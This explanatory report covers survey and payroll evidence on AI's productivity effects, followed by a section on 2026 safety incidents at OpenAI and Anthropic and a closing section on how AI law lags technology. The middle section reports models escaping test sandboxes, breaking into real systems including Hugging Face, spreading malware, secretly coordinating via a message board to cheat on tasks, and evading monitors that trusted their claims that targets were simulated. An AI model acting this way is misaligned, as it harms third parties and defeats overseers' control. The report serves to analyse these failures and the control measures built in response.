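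Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, 1.8 of them with AI, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The employee then does 41.8 hours' worth of work, a gain of 4.5 per cent. If AI cuts the time by only a fifth, the gain is 1.1 per cent. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size amid normal variation in sales.

### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. By comparison, output per man-hour in American factories grew by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s.

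The average expected productivity gain depends heavily on a minority of firms. About 60 per cent of firms expected no effect, 25 per cent expected a gain of less than 5 per cent, and 12 per cent expected a larger gain. The answer options did not distinguish a gain of 6 per cent from one of 60, and Yotzov and colleagues treated the smaller gains as 2.5 per cent and all the larger ones as 7.5 per cent. If the firms expecting larger gains really expected 20 per cent, the average would be about 2.9 per cent instead of 1.4.

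Executives can predict their firms' sales growth a year ahead with some accuracy. A forecast ten percentage points higher was associated with actual growth about five points higher. But executives have far less experience predicting what a new technology will do over three years.

In the United States, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent, while executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2 per cent. Employees who expect more jobs have less reason to resist AI than the football cutters in Pakistan had to resist the new die, but they could become more resistant if they learn what their executives expect.

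Yotzov and colleagues put the share of firms reporting no effect at "over 80%" in the February version of their paper. The March revision gives the higher figures, but both versions use the same survey, which predates the new models of 2026. If METR's time horizon has kept doubling every four months, it has grown more than fivefold since the survey closed.

The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. So far, results can be compared over time only for Britain. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent, and the productivity gain they expected over three years rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent.

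More recent evidence from other sources still points to small effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff review mostly completed in June, concluded that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. It attributed the recent rise in US productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

### Why perceived gains exceed measured ones

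For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance executives similar questions at about the same time. More than half of their companies had invested in AI. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025.

The researchers also calculated AI's effect on productivity from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to it. For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 1 per cent and its headcount by 0.5 per cent, revenue per employee rises by about 0.5 per cent. By this measure, AI had raised productivity by about 0.8 per cent in high-skill services such as finance, and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

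Baslandze and colleagues think the perceived gains were larger than the revenue-based gains because revenue takes time to respond and does not yet reflect better quality. A firm early in a productivity J-curve would show the same gap, but so would a firm whose executives overestimate AI or whose staff spend the time they save on work that brings in no money. If the J-curve explanation is right, revenue should eventually catch up. The executives expected the revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026, so the next round of data will partly test this explanation.

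The gains were most closely linked to investments aimed at new products or at serving customers better, and less closely to cost-cutting. This fits the argument that firms benefit more when they change what they do than when they speed up an existing task. However, firms with good ideas for new products may have been growing faster anyway.

### What Danish payroll records add

Employment records can show changes that managers overlook or prefer not to report. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) tracked the monthly payrolls of Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, and then compared adopters with non-adopters. Relative to non-adopters, employment at adopters was 6 per cent below its earlier trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

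The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. They mostly hired fewer people rather than laying off staff, and the effect was strongest in the occupations most exposed to AI. Wages did not change. These firms employ too few people for the effect to show up in national employment.

This seems to conflict with what executives report elsewhere. In the US Census survey that Tabarrok describes, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about firms in its region.

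But most American businesses were not using AI, and a survey question covering only six months would miss much of an effect that took more than two years to build up. Managers may also forget to count the people they never hired. The firms that adopted AI in 2023 were unusually early, so later adopters may behave differently.

The Danish results give some reason to think that something has changed inside firms, but they do not show that AI raised productivity. A firm that hires fewer people might be producing the same output with a smaller staff, or it might be growing more slowly. Managers who expected slow growth may also have been keener to try AI, and comparing each firm with its own earlier path would not fully correct for that.

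### Do 95 per cent of AI projects fail?

People often say that 95 per cent of corporate AI projects fail, and attribute the figure to a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. A failure rate like this means little without a definition of a project and of success. Suppose 100 firms consider an AI tool, 30 test it and 10 put it into regular use. If success means regular use, the failure rate is 90 per cent among firms that considered the tool, but 67 per cent among those that tested it. If success also requires higher profits within six months, and only three firms achieve them, the rate among all 100 firms rises to 97 per cent.

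In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity. A headline could similarly present this as a failure rate, but 31 per cent of the firms did not use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about one user in six had seen an effect. Many of the other users may only have paid for a few subscriptions, without starting any project that could fail.

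If the deadline is short, every firm that is still reorganising also counts as a failure. The 95 per cent figure therefore cannot show whether the AI was poor, the firm was slow or the evaluation came too early.

### Small teams that strain the rest of the company

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, describes much larger gains than the surveys do. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), he writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people several months, but they also interfere with the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, which leads to political fights inside the company.

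This evidence comes from executives Mollick does not name, and he does not say how they measured productivity. A team could finish a prototype in a tenth of the usual time but leave the testing, documentation and customer support to other departments. Executives are also more likely to talk about their most impressive teams than about those that tried AI and gave up.

The claims and the surveys may both be accurate. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and five teams of three become ten times as productive. They then do the work of 150 people instead of 15, which raises the company's total output by 2.7 per cent. If they became a hundred times as productive, the company's output would rise by about 30 per cent, and its executives would almost certainly notice. Gains near the top of Mollick's range must therefore be rare, or most of the extra work must be held up before it reaches customers.

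Mollick argues that companies struggle to benefit from AI because AI products mostly serve one person at a time. A company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts, which don't by themselves help those employees work together.

### Five months with an AI colleague at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, describes an AI agent that worked with whole teams and was used by more than 20 of them over five months. The agent had its own account and could get the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. It could also act without being asked, for example by reporting a bug or scheduling a meeting.

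Some of the agent's work was clearly useful. One engineer had sent colleagues a design document, which got lost in the team's chat. A month later the agent found it, and the engineer's technical lead approved it. In another team, the agent found a bug in a way that an engineer thought no human would have tried.

Much of the trouble came from unwritten rules. The agent treated old notes as current and flagged differences between successive drafts as mistakes. One morning, developers in one team had to stop work to deal with its comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, and it posted a link to a poster whose owner did not want anyone to see it yet. When the agent replied to a request for help in a group chat, sometimes nobody handled the problem because colleagues assumed that a person was already doing so.

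A company could prevent some of these failures by marking outdated documents and listing who deals with which bugs. That would be an organisational change, like rearranging machines after the line shafts had gone. But a new employee would probably learn after one complaint not to bother the vice-president, whereas a user who told the agent to respond less often could not see whether it had stored the instruction. The study therefore gives examples of both slow organisations and inadequate tools, sometimes in the same incident.

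The findings come from interviews with 17 people in 11 of the teams. Four of the 17 people had used the agent for only a week. The researchers deliberately chose some people with good opinions of it and some with bad ones. They did not measure productivity, so the interviews cannot show whether the agent saved more time than it took. Some co-authors had built the agent, but a separate group of researchers did the interviews and analysis.

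### Is AI still too unreliable for real work?

In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42 per cent of the companies that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 considered it too immature, and 36 per cent said their staff lacked the training to use it. Some of these companies may have based their opinions of AI on older models.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. The best models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

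In November, Epoch published another round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for companies that use AI to check AI-generated work.

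This is further evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how much of a job AI can do. But Epoch used a few tasks from one research organisation, and work that falls short of an employee's standard can still save an employee time. Two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer can check a date or a quotation quickly, but needs much longer to notice that a report has missed the most interesting result in the data.

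Whether an unreliable AI is worth using depends on how the organisation checks its work. Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task without AI. With AI, the person spends c hours on instructions and checking, and has to redo a share e of the tasks from scratch. The average time per task is then

c + e × h

If a task takes a person eight hours without AI, checking the AI's attempt takes two hours, and the person redoes 35 per cent of the tasks, the average is 4.8 hours per task, a saving of 40 per cent. If checking takes six hours instead, the average rises to 8.8 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI. Whether the same model saves an office time therefore depends on how long its work takes to check. Both averages assume that the person catches every failure, which Epoch's findings suggest would often require an expert.

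Some consultants and researchers put nearly all the blame on organisations. The HBS AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* summarises an article which argues that model quality is rarely the main obstacle. Its example is a professional-services firm in more than 170 countries that had dozens of versions of what was supposed to be the same process, so no single AI system could easily fit them all. But the argument draws on a meeting of leaders from a dozen organisations, and one of the article's three authors is a marketing executive at Microsoft, which sells AI and so has an interest in blaming its customers' workflows.

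### How to tell slow organisations from inadequate tools

The best evidence for an organisational obstacle comes from software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared, among 718 firms, those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet adopted them. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, the hold-up was in code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A shortage of reviewers could explain the longer reviews, and worse code from the AI could explain the extra revisions. Both probably contributed to the hold-up.

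Bick and colleagues found that some workers use AI while others with very similar jobs do not. This is further evidence against blaming the tools alone, because if AI were too weak for a task, nearly everyone doing that task should avoid using it. Those who don't use AI may lack training or permission, though they may also handle harder cases that a survey cannot distinguish.

The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a firm changed only one thing:

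| What researchers could observe | If organisations are the obstacle | If tools are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A firm gets a better model but keeps its workflow | Output barely changes | Output rises soon afterwards |
| A firm redesigns its workflow but keeps its model | Output rises | Output barely changes |
| New and old firms use the same model | New firms gain much more | Both gain little |
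| A firm records why AI's work goes unused | Most of it waits for approval or a handover | Most of it is not good enough |

A company with many similar branches could test the first two predictions in one experiment. It would randomly give each branch a better model, a new workflow, both or neither. It would then compare how much finished work customers accept from each group, because counting drafts or lines of code would include work that never passes review.

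A firm might need both a better model and a new workflow to gain much. Suppose output rises by 2 per cent with the better model alone, by 3 per cent with the new workflow alone and by 20 per cent with both. The model and the workflow are then complements, so neither can be singled out as the real obstacle.

Such an experiment would need to run long enough for staff to learn the new workflow, perhaps a year. AI companies would release several new models in that time. The company would have to keep some branches on the old model throughout, while its competitors switched to better ones.

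## Safety procedures inside the companies that build AI

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests, and both had been slow to notice or to act. These companies use new AI models before anyone else and employ many of the people who understand them best, which suggests that unfamiliarity with AI is not the only reason organisations adapt slowly.

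The tests measure how well a new model can attack computer systems, so the company knows which safeguards the model needs before release. To see the model's full ability, testers switch off protections that would normally block an attack. They depend on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real targets.

### Anthropic's open internet connection

Irregular, an outside company, built some of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude. In these tests, Claude had to find a secret on a practice network and was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither knew about the connection. Either could have found it by checking the network before the tests or by watching the logs. Anthropic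 chose not to assign blame, so its account does not establish which company was responsible for these checks.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene.

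Anthropic started looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. Two days later it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

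The outdated assumption was that a test with only fictional targets carries little risk, which might have been reasonable for a model that could do little harm if it got online. Anthropic also admitted, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, check that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may access, and monitor it live.

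In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted considerable evidence that the targets were real in ways that let them carry on. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so closing the internet connection fixed only part of the problem.

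### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During training in May, AI agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for downloading software. By 26 May they had also used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

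OpenAI's technical report describes another missed chance. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the download service. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

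OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so this estimate may be too favourable. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff looked at the evidence on 27 June and let the test continue.

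OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Its own rules focused on models that were ready for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied to models deployed outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, required safeguards during development only for models whose dangerous capabilities reached a "Critical" threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to receive that rating. The model behind most of the July attack had no such rating, so the requirement for safeguards during development did not cover it.

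Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

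Other companies had these problems too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst.

### OpenAI's pauses and reforms

OpenAI announced its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within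 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, a model that should have been offline contacted an external chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

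By November it had reorganised its procedures around three stages, which it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
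| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. But the reviewers are not independent of the company, and OpenAI's 2025 framework let its leaders reject the group's recommendations.

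Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. If staff had been able to use it as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the escape would have lasted less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Most of that time would have been spent waiting for the alert, so making Control Room faster would now help very little.

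OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Aviation and nuclear power use "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new capabilities make it hard to match those industries' rigour. It has guidelines and is still working on a framework.

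At least one check has stopped a model before release. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that this persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour.

### Tests and staff that fall behind

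Anthropic had run short of capacity to check training exercises months before it discovered the incidents. The company has to make sure that an exercise doesn't reward cheating before a model practises on it. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing exercises faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each, which created the same bottleneck as code review in software firms. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty exercises stayed in use too long.

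That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked safety tests in this effort, especially those run with outside companies. Claude had already attacked real systems in such tests in January and April, and nobody had noticed. OpenAI also moved staff to safety work after July, but did not say how many in its announcement.

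Companies also need to replace their tests often. Anthropic's first cybersecurity tests, in February 2025, used 40 challenges, and the company has added others as models improved. But a test that is hard enough for the next model may also encourage it to misbehave. In the test that OpenAI ran in July, agents that could not find a legitimate answer looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

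After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test therefore suggests an improvement but can't show how often those models would attack a real network.

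### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers are also short of time. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. By then, a capability that doubles every four months would have grown by about half.

Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models it had deployed by summer 2025. It concluded that the risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. In October, METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

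METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

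Anthropic had disclosed some lapses itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

By METR's reasoning, Anthropic would need better evidence about its safeguards and its models' behaviour before the models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An assurance that depends on limited capability gets weaker as the models improve, even if the company's procedures stay just as good.

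### How the companies answered their critics

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

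OpenAI's actions partly support this reply. It paused training twice and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but both pauses came after a model had escaped its sandbox. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September.

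In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The next month, however, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), and in November he delayed training of its next model. Amodei has conceded much of the critics' case about speed, but not that Anthropic has been irresponsible. He maintains that it has tried to put caution first.

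### Catching up, or built for the previous model?

One reading of 2026 is that the companies' procedures catch up after each failure. The time they took to notice and respond supports it:

| Failure | Time until someone at the company noticed | Further time until the company stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known incident, January | About seven months | Already over |
| OpenAI's message board, May | About two weeks | About eight weeks |
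| OpenAI's escape, September | 18 minutes or less | About two and a half hours |

In Liu's terms, the observational and institutional lags both shrank from weeks or months to hours or less. But the September escape was the kind of event OpenAI had just extended its monitoring to catch. Less obvious failures may still take months to emerge. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

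The other reading is that companies always build their procedures for the previous model. Anthropic spent the spring repairing its training exercises and internal security, and then discovered failures in its tests. OpenAI spent part of August strengthening its research environments, and a model found another gap in September. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of past incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the most worrying case because they too accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its targets were simulated.

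Some of the new procedures are less tied to a particular model. OpenAI now uses its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes, so the attacks become stronger as the models improve. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. OpenAI could then repair these weaknesses before they led to an accident. This is better evidence that a company is catching up with AI than a quick response after an accident.

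This helps most during research, when OpenAI can keep a model isolated. Once staff use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's own behaviour, although it says it cannot yet rely on that behaviour alone to prevent harm even during research. Its procedures are therefore most likely to fall behind in the later stages.

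Even well-run procedures might not be enough for much stronger AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The incidents of 2026 cannot show whether he is right, because they involved models that METR still considered too limited to pose a high risk of catastrophe.

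## Why law falls behind technology, and whether it always does

OpenAI reorganised its safety procedures within about four months of its models' attack on Hugging Face. Legislatures move more slowly. The European Union's AI Act took three years from proposal to publication, and some of its duties will not apply until 2028. Legal scholars have two standard explanations for such delays, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma. They describe different difficulties, although people often mention them together.

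### Too slow, or too early to know

The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book on the gap between new technologies and their legal and ethical oversight. The writer Larry Downes similarly claims that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for American actuaries, considers some delay normal and uses the term only when the lag is excessive.

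David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

Law can fall behind technology because parliaments act slowly or because they don't know which harms to prevent in a technology's first year. Solving one problem would not solve the other. The long wait for workers' compensation in the United States was mostly a problem of speed, because the harm was visible and Germany had already adopted a remedy.

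Some of the slowness is deliberate. Margan notes that regulators often wait for a technology to mature, because they expect their rules to last and don't want to write them for something that soon disappears. Other causes are less defensible. Several regulators may have to agree on who is responsible, and drafting a rule can take months or years before the public sees it. Some companies also exploit the delay by growing in a legal grey area until they have too many users to be banned, as Margan says Uber did under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Slow lawmaking then makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, since control becomes harder while regulators wait.

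### How ChatGPT disrupted the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the first draft was not late. But it classified AI systems by how risky their uses were, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to fit neatly into one category. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, which poses little risk until someone uses it for mental health advice.

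After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the EU sped up its negotiations to deal with such models. Member governments and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on them, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. This was mainly a Collingridge problem, because lawmakers had started early but could not foresee what they would need to regulate.

The delays since then have had more to do with speed:

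| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards for high-risk systems |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss two deadlines |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules and their enforcement begin |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears |
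| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The standards set out in practical terms how companies can comply. A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The only standard published so far, on quality management, came 41 months after the request. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. It points companies instead to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

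The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Garrigues notes that it was published only nine days before the original deadline of 2 August. The EU can therefore legislate in about eight months, at least when the main purpose is to postpone existing duties.

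The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now begin 16 months later than planned. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold in that time. Even then, the duties may not be enforced. National enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) points out that no country can use them until it has set up its authority.

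Whether the postponement does harm depends on whether the duties are worthwhile. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. On this view, the EU should have changed the duties, and the 16 months will be wasted unless it uses them to do so.

### A threshold that counts the wrong computing

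The AI Act also shows how a rule can become outdated while its wording stays the same. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, if its training compute (the total number of calculations used to train it) exceeds 10²⁵. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it.

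Lawmakers chose training compute as a measure largely because the figure is easy to obtain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommended using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and basing decisions about further safeguards on measures of capability and risk. The researcher Sara Hooker was already warning that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) responded that Hooker had paid too little attention to the thresholds' limited intended role.

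Developers then found ways to improve a model's answers by using more computing power during inference, when the model responds to a question. One simple method is to let the model try many times. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts the chance of success is 63 per cent, and with 300 it is 95 per cent. The extra attempts do not change the model's training compute, so its legal status stays the same.

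The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses these thresholds to illustrate how AI can change while governments are still making policy. It says that extra computing at the time of use "may challenge" the thresholds' effectiveness. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests how large the effect could be. A capability that would need 10²⁶ training calculations if the model answered in a single pass might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model could use much more computing for each answer.

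However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these methods stop helping after a certain point. In the example above, a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from 300 attempts. More training also still improves models, so the threshold continues to cover the largest ones, but it is now a less reliable sign that every model below it is safe.

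Lawmakers could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from extra computing during use. Counting that computing directly would be harder. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that several parties can run parts of the same job in parallel, and that one run can store results for another to use later. It is then unclear what a regulator should add together. An agent that keeps learning while it works also makes training harder to separate from use.

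Technology is only one of the obstacles. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI while people use it, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a capable government that ran the AI itself and wanted to evade the rules.

### Three bills in Congress

In the United States, political positions have moved much faster than legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In July, with Trahan's support, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules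 for advanced AI* (2026).

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House. By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
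|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions |

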